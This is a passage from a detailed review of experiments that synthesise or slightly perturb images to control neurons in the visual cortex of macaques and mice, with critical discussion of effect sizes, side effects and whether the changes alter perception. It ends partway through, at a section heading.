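Here $\phi(x)$ is an artificial network's internal activity for picture $x$, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ come from the fit. Middle layers of a network predict V4 best and later layers predict IT best, according to research reviewed in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023).

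Next, the program follows the gradient of $\hat r_i$, much as an attack on a classifier follows the gradient of the loss, but it can start from noise and change the image by any amount. Finally, the researchers show the resulting image to the same animal and compare the recorded response with the prediction.

That last step is a demanding test of the model, because the optimised picture may look nothing like the pictures used for fitting, and optimisation favours anything that raises the prediction, including the model's mistakes. If the high prediction came from such a mistake, the neuron's firing would hardly change.

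### Raising one V4 site and holding the others down

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this method on 107 sites in V4, the middle stage of the ventral stream, in three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the recordings, describes the 640 pictures as natural-looking and greyscale, each showing a computer-rendered object (a car, a fruit, a face) at a random size and position on an unrelated background. Each picture appeared 31 to 51 times, and the response was the average spike count between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. The model of each site used the internal activity of AlexNet.

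One of the researchers' two goals, the "stretch" test, was to make a site fire more strongly than it had for any of the natural-looking pictures. They succeeded for 68% of the sites they targeted, compared with about 1% expected by chance, and the typical gain was around 40%.

The natural maximum is the strongest response to any of the 640 pictures in the set. Those pictures showed only 64 different objects, pasted onto random backgrounds, which is a narrow sample of what a monkey sees in its life. An untested photograph might have driven some of these sites as hard as the synthesised images did. The result is still impressive as a prediction, because the model had to identify an effective picture without any data on the site's response to it.

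In the "one-hot" test, the aim was to raise one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. This is harder, since many of the sites had overlapping receptive fields. (A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus affects its firing.) Simply making that part of the picture brighter or busier would tend to excite them all. The program therefore needs a score that rises with the target's predicted response and falls with everybody else's, such as

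$$S(x)=\frac{e^{\hat r_t(x)}}{\sum_i e^{\hat r_i(x)}},$$

which approaches 1 only when the target site $t$ is predicted to respond far more strongly than the rest.

Bashivan and colleagues report success for 76% of the targets, again against a chance level of about 1%. An attempt could count as a success even if other sites still responded, and the researchers call the method "not yet perfect". The experiment recorded from an average of about 36 sites per animal, but V4 contains millions of neurons, so an image that isolated one recorded site may also have excited many unrecorded neurons.

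### Corners and checkerboards in the mouse

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1. They trained a network from scratch to predict the recordings, rather than using one already trained to classify photographs. The network had three convolutional layers shared across all the neurons and a separate linear readout for each neuron. The researchers then computed a "most exciting image" for each neuron they wanted to test and showed it to the same mouse. These images drove their target neurons significantly better than control images did.

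The images were also unexpected. Textbooks describe V1 neurons as edge detectors, and the usual test stimulus is a Gabor patch, a small set of blurred stripes at one angle. Sinz told Medical Xpress (2019) that checkerboards or sharp corners worked best for some neurons. The method was therefore useful for more than controlling neurons, because it also corrected a description based on hand-picked stimuli.

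*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the same approach to test how much a most exciting image can change before the neuron's response drops. For each neuron, the study computed variants of the image that should keep activity high and compared them with controls made by changing the image in random directions. Every control was closer to the original, pixel for pixel, than any of the variants, yet the controls evoked only about 55% as much activity. The difference was clear across the population but reached significance in only about a fifth of individual neurons after correction for multiple tests. So even in mouse V1, the pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to how differently a neuron will respond to them.

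### Letting the firing rate direct the search

Ponce and colleagues worked without a model of the neuron. They used an image generator, a network trained on over a million photographs, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. A search algorithm changed the numbers and chose which lists to keep based on how strongly the neuron responded to their pictures.

Each experiment started with 40 random grey textures. The monkey kept its gaze on a point while each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the computer counted spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the picture came on. The computer kept the ten lists of numbers with the highest scores and made 30 new ones by combining lists that had scored well and randomly changing some of their numbers. The generator drew the next 40 pictures from these lists, and the cycle repeated. A session lasted one to three hours and up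 to 250 generations, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking. A session of 250 generations produced about 7,500 different pictures.

This method doesn't use a model of the neuron, so its results don't depend on how accurate such a model is. However, it needs more recording time, and it can find only images that the generator can produce. Each new target also requires a new search, whereas a fitted model can be used to compute images for many targets overnight.

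Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the IT cortex of six monkeys. Responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. The strongest response to evolved pictures was significantly higher than the strongest response to natural pictures in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21.

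The researchers tested one neuron more carefully. Over 210 generations, the pictures selected by its firing had evolved into a brown form topped by a rounder pink and brown patch with small dark spots. Two days later, the researchers showed the best picture from each generation again, mixed with 2,550 natural ones, several times each. The later evolved pictures still produced the larger responses. The retest was needed because a search that keeps the highest-scoring pictures will also keep some that scored well by chance, and those would tend to score lower when measured again. Among the natural pictures, the neuron responded most to the heads and torsos of monkeys. Separate searches on other days produced similar brown forms.

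At another site, the natural pictures evoked a stronger response than the evolved picture, but by only four spikes per second. They showed the animals' daily caretaker in the required protective mask and gown. The evolved picture also looked somewhat like that person.

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure 252 times in two monkeys, using a different search algorithm (*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*). They used reference pictures they had already selected because the site responded strongly to them. The table gives the results for each monkey.

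| Area | Experiments | Final pictures beat the first generation | Final pictures beat the selected references | Generations to reach half the maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 border | 29 and 35 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% | 10.5 and 12.0 |
| V4 | 28 and 30 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% | 13.7 and 14.6 |
| IT | 70 and 60 | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% | 17.5 and 16.4 |

The search gets slower and less reliable further along the ventral stream. In IT, it improved on a well-chosen photograph only a little more than half the time. Rose and colleagues attribute the slower progress to more specific tuning. That seems right but may be incomplete, because all of these searches used the same generator, and a generator that renders edges easily and whole animals badly would produce the same trend.

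### One neuron, two generators

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, tested whether an evolved picture shows what the neuron encodes, for example whether a picture that looks like a masked face means the neuron detects masked faces. They ran two searches on the same site at the same time. One used DeePSim, a generator of the kind used in the earlier work, whose pictures mostly look like textures without coherent objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects and cannot easily produce anything else. They alternated the two sets of pictures at random, so that a drift in the recording or in the monkey's attention would affect both.

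After exclusions there were 154 paired sessions from two macaques. A search counted as successful if firing rose significantly above its starting level.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When both searches succeeded in posterior IT, the two kinds of picture were also about equally effective, with average normalised responses of 0.821 for textures and 0.820 for objects. But the pictures looked quite different. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, while the object generator produced a bird on grass, with a similar curved edge at the bird's neck.

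A physiologist might have called this a bird neuron after using only BigGAN, or a curvature neuron after using only DeePSim. Wang and Ponce conclude that such sites respond to local features found in many objects, and that the generator supplies most of the rest of the picture. That would also explain why a single neuron can respond strongly to photographs of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The resemblance Ponce and colleagues saw between evolved pictures and monkeys or familiar people should therefore be interpreted more modestly. Some part of the picture drove the neuron, and the generator added what usually appears with that part in the photographs it was trained on.

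The evidence for shared features is convincing in the printed examples but rather thin on average. Wang and Ponce estimated which visual features in each picture predicted the responses. The estimates from two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for searches at different sites. A separate measure of similarity between the final pictures gave 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. Both differences are statistically reliable, but a gap of 0.017 is so small that a site could still be responding to two unrelated things. Most of the recordings also picked up several neurons at once, so in some sessions the texture may have excited one neuron and the object a neighbouring one.

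The timing of the response distinguished textures from objects better than the average firing rate did. Neurons in posterior IT responded more strongly to textures from 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and more strongly to objects from 110 milliseconds on. Both searches had optimised the firing rate averaged from 50 to 200 milliseconds, and in that average the difference largely disappeared.

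Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on units in artificial networks. The texture generator's images activated the units more strongly at every layer, even the last, which classifies objects. Posterior IT showed no such preference, so a network that predicts IT responses to photographs well may still predict poorly which images excite IT most.

### How much control this is

Experiments with synthesised pictures show that someone can raise a neuron's firing by choosing what the animal looks at. Physiologists have been able to do this to some degree since they first showed animals a bar on a card, but the new methods make the effect stronger and more selective. These experiments don't show that someone could hide the effect in an ordinary photograph, because an evolved picture isn't made to resemble an original photograph and can look like a swirl of brown and pink.

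The monkeys also did not have to report anything. They got drops of fluid for keeping their eyes on a point. The recordings therefore do not show whether a monkey saw anything odd when the images drove a site 40% above its natural maximum.

The experimental conditions also make these effects easier to produce and detect. Averaging over 31 to 51 displays reduces the random variation in a response roughly six- or sevenfold, so an effect that is obvious in the average could be hard to detect in a single glance. In the evolution experiments, Wang and Ponce showed each picture only once, but they judged success on blocks of 25 to 40 pictures. Keeping the gaze still also holds the picture in place over the receptive field. A freely moving eye jumps several times a second, and after each jump the neuron would receive a different part of the picture.

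These experiments also control few neurons. Evolution experiments usually optimise images for one site. The one-hot test of Bashivan and colleagues shaped the activity of a few dozen sites at a time, but the target pattern was simple, with one site's activity raised and the rest lowered. Recognising an object involves many thousands of neurons, and nobody yet knows how many of them one would have to control, or how precisely, to change what the animal recognises.

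### Supernormal stimuli

The closest precedent for these pictures is the supernormal stimulus, known from research on animal behaviour. This is an artificial object that triggers a natural response more strongly than the real thing does. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own. They also found that herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Both responses depend on a few features, which an experimenter can exaggerate beyond anything in nature.

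Much of this also applies to neurons driven by synthesised images. Medical Xpress more or less made the comparison in its 2019 headline, *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*. Margaret Livingstone, the senior researcher on that work, suggested to Discover magazine that many neurons code for how things differ from everything else, and so respond most to extremes that nobody ever sees. That explanation would also fit the gull chicks.

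No one can show a neuron every natural image, so it is hard to establish that a synthesised picture drives it more strongly than any of them would. Artificial networks can be tested on far more images. Ponce and colleagues tried their search on units of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, and most of the evolved pictures activated their unit more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For a unit that detects honeycombs, the evolved picture was about 1.4 times as effective as the best photograph. A monkey's neuron can be tested with a few thousand photographs at most, and even in that smaller comparison, the evolved pictures don't always produce the strongest response in IT.

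More of the same feature often doesn't give more response in these neurons, contrary to what the comparison suggests. After successful searches with BigGAN, Wang and Ponce varied the final picture step by step in many directions. Among the directions that clearly affected firing, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve, with the response falling off on either side of a peak, and only 12% gave a steady ramp. When the search had failed to raise firing much, ramps were more common than bell curves (36% against 25%), presumably because the search had stopped before reaching a peak.

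The more serious difference is that the giant egg and the striped rod were supernormal because of how Tinbergen's birds acted on them, whereas the synthesised pictures have an exceptional effect on a recorded site, which is one small part of a visual system. Other neurons may respond to the same picture in a way that leaves the animal certain it is looking at a meaningless pattern.

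## Small image changes that move neurons in IT cortex

Pictures synthesised to drive a neuron need not resemble any photograph. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from photographs and allowed only very small changes, with L2 budgets from 1 to 10. They measured how far such changes could shift the responses of sites in a monkey's IT cortex, and whether the responses of units in artificial networks shifted more or less. They write that they and others in the field had thought IT neurons were unlikely to react to changes this small.

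A budget of 1 is less than it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white (1.73).

### Six days with one monkey

Guo and colleagues define the sensitivity of site $i$ to changes in photograph $x$ as the largest shift in its response $r_i$ that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

$$s_i(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|$$

They average this over photographs and divide it by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. A result of 1 means the worst perturbation moves the response by one standard deviation on average. The division also removes the units, so they can compare a site's response, measured in spikes per second, with that of a network unit, whose scale is arbitrary.

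Finding that maximum for a neuron requires an encoding model, and the researchers improved theirs over six days of recording from 21 sites in one monkey. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a random linear map from one of its later layers to the 21 sites. Each day the program computed perturbations for every site, some to raise the response and some to lower it, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect. The monkey then saw the original and perturbed pictures in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, in a session lasting about five hours. The researchers then retrained the whole model on the day's recordings and used it to compute the next day's pictures.

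This procedure is adversarial training with the monkey's neural responses as the labels. When a perturbation exploited an error in the model, the neurons did not respond as predicted, and retraining corrected the error. At a budget of 1, the shift in the recorded responses grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The final model was still imperfect, so the measured sensitivities are lower bounds.

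Noise could still have inflated the measured changes. A site's response varies even when the picture stays the same, so the absolute difference between two noisy readings is almost always above zero. Guo and colleagues therefore used the previous day's model to predict the direction of each change, and counted any change in the opposite direction as negative. Pure noise then averages to zero. If the model sometimes predicts the wrong direction, the estimate is too low, which is safer here than an overestimate.

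Random noise and blends with another photograph changed responses at the IT sites much less than computed perturbations of the same size did. Physiologists who tested small changes without a model would therefore have seen neurons that looked stable.

### Dogs that outdo the favourite category

The table converts the main budgets to levels and gives one finding for each.

| L2 size | Root-mean-square change (levels) | Finding |
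|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | People distinguish altered from identical pictures 51% of the time (chance is 50%) |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | One site responds to altered dogs as strongly as to its favourite category |
| 4.0 | 2.6 | The average site responds to its least favourite category as strongly as to its favourite |
| 10 | 6.6 | The average site fires at 310 spikes per second, against 216 for its favourite category |

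The researchers identified each site's preferred and least preferred categories by comparing its responses to unaltered photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Dogs were the least preferred category for the site in the second row, but a change averaging under two levels per colour value made it respond to a dog as it did to its most preferred pictures. Its responses to ordinary photographs alone might have suggested that it codes for something dogs lack. At a budget of 10, altered pictures from the least preferred categories raised the responses of 17 sites well above their responses to the preferred categories.

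The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of the neuron's favourite category. This fits Wang and Ponce's finding that very different pictures can drive the same IT site through some local feature they share. Guo and colleagues conclude that a neuron's category preference isn't stable when a photograph is changed slightly, and that "object detector" describes the neuron poorly. The ranking of categories may still be accurate for unaltered photographs, which are what a monkey normally sees.

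At all 21 sites, the response shifted reliably further as the budget rose from 1 to 10. The researchers also tested three sites with 100 starting photographs and ten repeats of each picture, and found the same pattern for most of the photographs. They infer that a small change to almost any photograph can disturb a given site.

The 51% in the table comes from 50 people recruited online, who saw two pictures in quick succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether the pictures were identical. When the pictures were obviously different, they were right 97.4% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain their failure with the perturbed ones. But someone who could switch between the pictures for a minute might do better.

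### Neurons against network units

Guo and colleagues then made the same measurement on units in the last layer before classification in three networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations changed a typical unit's response by more than ten times the standard deviation of its responses to clean photographs. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. So far, this supports the common view that a primate's visual system is far more stable than a network.

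The other two networks had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3, and their units were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The program is unlikely to have underestimated the networks' sensitivity by much, because it had full access to their weights and kept the best of 100 attempts for each unit. Better perturbations could only raise the estimate for the monkey, which strengthens the conclusion that these networks' units are at least as stable as neurons in IT.

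This conclusion concerns individual neurons and doesn't directly show how robust recognition is, because recognition depends on many neurons together. If a perturbation raises one neuron's activity and a later stage of the brain averages that neuron with a thousand others, the effect may disappear. A network's final step could do something similar, but adversarially trained networks still lose a good deal of accuracy under attack. So two systems with equally sensitive units could differ greatly in how often they misname an object. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their result is puzzling, and suggest that either primates' object recognition is less robust than previously thought, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors across the population or further downstream.

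The sample was also small, at 21 sites in one animal. A perturbation that excites one neuron at a site may suppress its neighbour, so single neurons could be more sensitive than whole sites.

### Moving some sites and sparing the others

Guo and colleagues perturbed images to affect one site at a time, without limiting the effects on other sites. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried something harder in six experiments on three macaques. They tried to shift the joint activity of a small population of IT sites in a direction chosen beforehand, while changing it as little as possible in every other direction.

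On the first day of the two-day procedure, the monkey viewed 10,000 to 11,000 ImageNet photographs, twice each. Each photograph appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, with eight photographs per trial. Including pauses between trials, this takes nearly two hours even if the monkey never looks away. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to usually ten sites, using the layer and training budget that had worked best for Guo and colleagues. On photographs not used in the fitting, the six models' average accuracies ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 after correction for noise, where 1 would be perfect.

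After the overnight computation, the monkey saw the original and perturbed pictures in random order, typically 40 times each.

Let $f(x)$ be the model's predicted responses of $n$ sites to photograph $x$. The perturbation $\delta$ is predicted to change them by

$$\Delta = f(x+\delta)-f(x).$$

The researchers describe the goal by a direction $u$, a list of $n$ numbers with a total length of 1. To raise the third site alone, $u$ has a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. To raise two sites equally, it has 0.71 in both places. On-target modulation is the part of the change that lies along $u$, and off-target modulation is the typical change in each of the other directions:

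$$m=\Delta\cdot u,\qquad o=\frac{\lVert \Delta-m\,u\rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

In simple form, the program looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; m \quad\text{subject to}\quad o\le b.$$

In practice it applies a very heavy penalty whenever $o$ exceeds $b$. $b$ limits side effects in the neurons and is separate from any limit on the pixels. The researchers set $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations because a stricter limit also reduces the on-target effect the model can achieve.

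Both quantities are in standard deviations of the natural response, measured over about 50 ordinary photographs. The researchers also transformed the responses to remove correlations between sites, so that a picture exciting two sites that normally respond together would not count as two separate effects.

### A single site, worked through

Across the experiments, the typical on-target shift was 2.7 standard deviations. Suppose a site's responses to photographs average 50 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 15, and a photograph of a teapot evokes 45. The typical shift would add about 40, so the altered photograph would evoke about 85. If the site's responses follow a bell curve, fewer than one photograph in a hundred would evoke a response that strong. The researchers counted spikes over a 100-millisecond window, so the change amounts to about four extra spikes in that window.

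Single pictures gave an on-target to off-target ratio of 2.6 to 1, compared with about 1 to 1 expected for a shift in a random direction. With ten sites, the nine non-target sites would therefore typically move by about one standard deviation each, some up and some down, which is at least twice the side effect the program had allowed.

The ratio overstates the accuracy of the aim because it compares the intended shift with the average side effect in a single direction, and there are nine such directions. The nine side effects, each about one standard deviation, combine into a vector of length about 3.1, slightly longer than the intended shift of 2.7. The population therefore moves at an angle of nearly 50 degrees to the target direction. This is still far better than chance, since two random directions in ten dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

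Averaging the responses over several starting photographs improved the ratio to 4.9 to 1, or an angle of a little over 30 degrees. The on-target shift is the same for every photograph, while the side effects point in different directions and partly cancel. If the side effects were unrelated from one photograph to the next, averaging over five to ten photographs would have reduced them by a factor of two to three. They fell by slightly less than a factor of two, so some of the side effect probably recurs across photographs.

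The averaging could matter in a real brain. An eye rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, but if a later brain area sums its input from IT over one or two seconds, it will receive something closer to the cleaner average. Nobody has recorded from such an area during this kind of experiment.

The average of 2.7 overrepresents directions that the model predicted would be easy. The researchers considered every way of raising one to five of ten sites equally, which gives 637 directions. In three experiments, they tested the eight directions predicted to be easiest and the two predicted to be hardest. In another, they drew ten from across the ranking.

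### Drawing a logo with firing rates

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues demonstrated this with a target pattern that has no biological meaning, the MIT logo. At full resolution, the logo would have required 91 IT sites, more than they could record reliably. They therefore divided it into eleven columns and used each column as a separate target for an IT population described by six numbers.

They also made the viewing more natural. They took large scenes photographed with a phone and cut eight separate crops from each, spaced as a viewer's successive glances might be. The monkey kept its gaze on a dot while the crops appeared one after another, each for 180 milliseconds with a 20-millisecond gap. Each scene had one unaltered sequence and eleven altered ones, one for each column of the logo.

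The researchers averaged the changes over the pictures and arranged the eleven results side by side as a heat map, in which the logo was clearly recognisable. The typical on-target shift was 2.9 standard deviations in this simulated viewing and 3.2 in the usual laboratory presentation, but the difference was not significant.

Each column of the logo was a separate pattern of activity across the same small population of neurons, recorded during different sequences. The logo appears only when the columns are lined up, so it was never present in the monkey's brain at any one moment. The test does show that the method can produce many different arbitrary patterns in one population, and that it still works when images are shown in rapid succession.

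A freely moving eye would make this harder. In the experiment, the computer set where the next "glance" would fall and had calculated its perturbation the night before. The researchers suggest, among other uses, altering what a person sees through augmented-reality glasses. Such a device would have to predict where the eye was about to land and compute a suitable change within a fraction of a second, whereas their program typically took 5,000 optimisation steps per picture.

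### Why the aim is imperfect

Some side effects may be unavoidable. IT neurons share inputs, so a picture that excites one will tend to affect others. The models reflect this, since the program could not find a perturbation that moved the target when the researchers set the permitted side effect to zero. Even with some side effects allowed, the models predicted a ratio of less than 10 to 1.

The recorded ratio was lower still, so the models overestimated how precise the method would be. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues offer three possible reasons: each animal's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network captures, the network may be a wrong model of any monkey's ventral stream, or the network may be right but the fitted map from it to the recorded sites may be inaccurate.

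They tested the last possibility in simulation by replacing the monkey's neurons with the network's own units. This made the model of vision exactly right, so any error had to come from the map. Even after fitting the map on as many pictures as ImageNet contains, they achieved a ratio five times lower than predicted. The shortfall in the monkeys, from a predicted ratio of under 10 to an actual ratio of 2.6, was no larger. Fitting errors alone could therefore explain it, although the simulation doesn't show that they do.

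The map is so far off, despite being fitted on over a million pictures, probably because photographs leave many of its weights undetermined. For example, fur and whiskers might be two features of the network that always rise and fall together in photographs. A map that gives each a weight of 1 then predicts the same responses to photographs as one that gives fur a weight of 2 and whiskers 0, or the reverse. But a perturbation can change fur without changing whiskers. If it raises fur by one unit, the three maps predict increases of 1, 2 and 0, and no amount of data from ordinary photographs would show which is right.

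*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Harvard, also found that predicting neurons' responses to natural images well does not ensure control over them. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust one that predicted IT responses almost equally well. The researchers used each network to synthesise images intended to produce a series of response levels at a recording site, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The two networks differed dramatically in how well their images controlled firing, and the robust network's images controlled it precisely.

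The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, published in October 2026, extends the comparison to more of the leading models. Each series of images was designed to drive a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its natural range. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting neural responses differed in how well they controlled them. None of this work repeats the test by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, which required leaving activity at the other sites unchanged, but it supports their choice of an adversarially trained model as a guide.

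Work by Muzellec and Kar, described in Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), seems to weaken the explanation that each monkey's brain is different. They recorded 288 IT sites in two macaques and tested how well networks and neurons predicted each other. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but many of the networks' features could not be predicted from the neurons. Each monkey's neurons, however, could be predicted from the other's. Networks therefore seem to contain features with no counterpart in the recorded activity, and a program that follows a network's gradient can alter those features without affecting the neurons. Larger networks predicted neurons better but were harder to predict from them. The evidence comes from responses to ordinary and stylised pictures of ten objects, though, so two monkeys whose neurons respond similarly to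 these might still react differently to a perturbation.

### Ten sites out of ten million neurons

The largest uncertainty is how the images affected neurons that nobody recorded. Each monkey had two or three arrays of 96 electrodes, but the researchers used only the roughly ten sites per experiment that responded most consistently to repeated pictures. IT contains roughly ten million neurons. The program can limit side effects only at the sites in its model, so it did nothing to prevent them elsewhere.

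How much these side effects matter depends on how many independent dimensions IT activity has. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues cite estimates of at least 1,000. If the perturbation moved each of 1,000 dimensions by as much as it moved the off-target ones in the experiments, the side effects would add up to a shift about twelve times as large as the intended one. That figure is only illustrative, because unrecorded dimensions might move more or less than recorded ones. The researchers say their measurements apply most safely to small populations of neurons, and they list studying larger ones as future work.

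The method is also better at raising activity than at lowering it. In the model, suppression produced smaller shifts than excitation, so the monkey experiments concentrated on excitation. One plausible reason is that a firing rate can't fall below zero, so a site that barely responds to a photograph can't be suppressed much further. The 2.7 figure is therefore weaker evidence that the method could silence the neurons that respond to a particular object than that it could excite them.

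Nor did the researchers find a single perturbation that would work on every photograph. Such a perturbation would act like a pair of tinted glasses, making the same change to whatever the viewer looked at, and would remove the need to compute a new one for every glance. They searched for one by penalising the program when its perturbations for different photographs differed from their average:

$$L_{\text{same}}=\frac{\text{average distance of the perturbations from their mean}}{\text{size of the mean perturbation}}$$

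Increasing the weight on this penalty shrank the predicted on-target shift until it disappeared. The effect of a perturbation therefore seems to depend on what is already in the picture. The search used one fitted model and 50 photographs, and no monkey saw the resulting images, so this is mainly evidence about the model. But the model overpredicts the effects of perturbations, so a universal perturbation that fails in the model would probably fail in a monkey too, unless it relied on something the model leaves out.

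In the model, seven standard Photoshop effects mostly produced much smaller on-target shifts and larger side effects than the computed perturbations did.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues remark that their altered pictures look nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not measure perception. The detection test by Guo and colleagues can't supply that measurement. Its 51% result is for perturbations of size 1, and the test measured whether people noticed that a picture had changed, not whether a dog had begun to look like something else.

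## Whether changing neurons changes what is seen

Tiny changes to a picture can greatly change the activity of neurons in IT cortex, but this does not by itself show that they change perception just as easily. A commenter in a GreaterWrong forum thread about the work of Guo and colleagues made that inference, treating the sensitivity of the monkey's neurons as the sensitivity of its concepts of "dog" and "snake".

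The conclusion depends on several premises. First, the perturbation has to change the activity of real neurons, not just a model's predictions, which can be fragile. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that imperceptible perturbations strongly changed the predictions of most of the encoding models they tested. Second, the animal's perception has to depend on IT activity. Third, that activity has to change in a way that matters to later stages of the brain, for example from the pattern typical of dogs towards the pattern typical of cats. Fourth, the error has to go uncorrected until the animal responds. Another commenter in the thread was willing to bet that the macaque would identify the dog correctly if it could look for more than 100 milliseconds.

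Recordings can show that the neurons move, but they leave the other premises open when the animal reports nothing.

### Sensitive neurons in a stable system

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reject the inference, arguing that robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system with several stages to be robust.

Suppose a later stage of the brain decides between "dog" and "cat" by averaging the responses of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron's response, measured in standard deviations, is +0.5 for a typical dog and −0.5 for a typical cat, and the animal sees a dog when the average is above zero. If a perturbation lowers one neuron's response by 2.7 standard deviations, the size of the typical shift that Gaziv and colleagues achieved in 2025, the average drops from 0.5 to 0.4973 and the animal still sees a dog. But if a perturbation lowers every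 neuron's response by 0.6 standard deviations, the average drops to −0.1 and the animal sees a cat, even though no single neuron's response changed much.

The sensitivity of single neurons does limit how far such a readout can move. If the later stage adds up the neurons with weights $w_i$, and no perturbation of a given size can move neuron $i$ by more than $s_i$, then the total can move by at most

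$$\sum_i |w_i|\,s_i.$$

In the example, every weight is 1/1,000. If each neuron could move by at most 0.4, the average could never reach zero, so the answer couldn't change. If each can move by 2.7, the average can move by at most 2.7, which is over five times what it takes to change the answer. Moving it that far would require one picture that pushes all 1,000 neurons the wrong way at once, and an experiment that targets one site at a time can't show whether such a picture exists. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that the results imply nothing about the robustness of perception as a whole. That is slightly too strong, because finding sensitive neurons removes a possible guarantee of stable perception, though it doesn't show that perception is unstable.

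Guo and colleagues were puzzled that neurons could be so sensitive while perception stayed stable. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that this is a paradox only if IT represents object categories sparsely, with a few neurons standing for each category. One site in the experiment fired most for photographs of pressure gauges until slightly altered photographs of dogs made it fire more. If the monkey still saw a dog, that site's activity can't have been enough to make it see a gauge. The reasoning is sound, but Lonnqvist and colleagues only assume that the monkey wasn't fooled, because nobody had tested what it saw.

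### Moving neurons with an electrode

Evidence that judgements depend on the activity of particular neurons came before all of this work and doesn't involve computed images. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, passed small currents into MT, an area of visual cortex where neighbouring neurons tend to respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. Monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots, some of which moved together, and reported the overall direction with an eye movement. When the current excited a cluster of neurons, the monkeys more often chose the direction to which that cluster responded most strongly. The effect was much like adding some real motion in that direction to the display.

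Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined this result with two others. Chemical damage to MT made monkeys worse at the task, and MT neurons were sensitive enough to the dots' motion to account for how well the monkeys performed.

*Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, 2006) reports the same kind of experiment in IT. Monkeys judged whether very noisy pictures showed a face, and stimulating clusters of face-selective neurons biased their answers towards "face". *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* (Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo, 2015) reports that silencing such clusters made monkeys worse at telling male from female faces.

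A monkey might learn to press "face" without seeing one, so its choices alone can't prove that its experience changed. People, however, can describe what they see. In *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) could reliably make three patients with electrodes in their brains see illusory motion by stimulating the MT complex.

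These experiments support the premise that perception depends on activity in visual cortex, including IT. They also suggest why an image perturbation might fail where a current succeeds. A current excites many neighbouring neurons with the same preference, so it moves the population in a direction that the judgement depends on, which a perturbation aimed at one site may not do. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (Moeller, Crapse and colleagues, 2017) found that stimulation strongly changed how monkeys perceived faces, but that the effect depended on hitting the centre of a face-selective region. The dots were also close to the limit of what the monkeys could judge, and the faces were buried in noise. A clear photograph of a dog gives much stronger evidence of a dog, which a few misfiring neurons are less likely to override.

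Knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to predict how stimulating it will change an animal's judgement. *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization* describes a monkey that judged whether surfaces were concave or convex. At eight IT sites, stimulation shifted its choices by an average of 12% towards the shape that the site preferred, with larger effects at more selective sites. In a parietal area that also contains neurons selective for such shapes, stimulation pushed the same monkey towards "concave" wherever the researchers placed the electrode.

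### Faces altered to match a neural pattern

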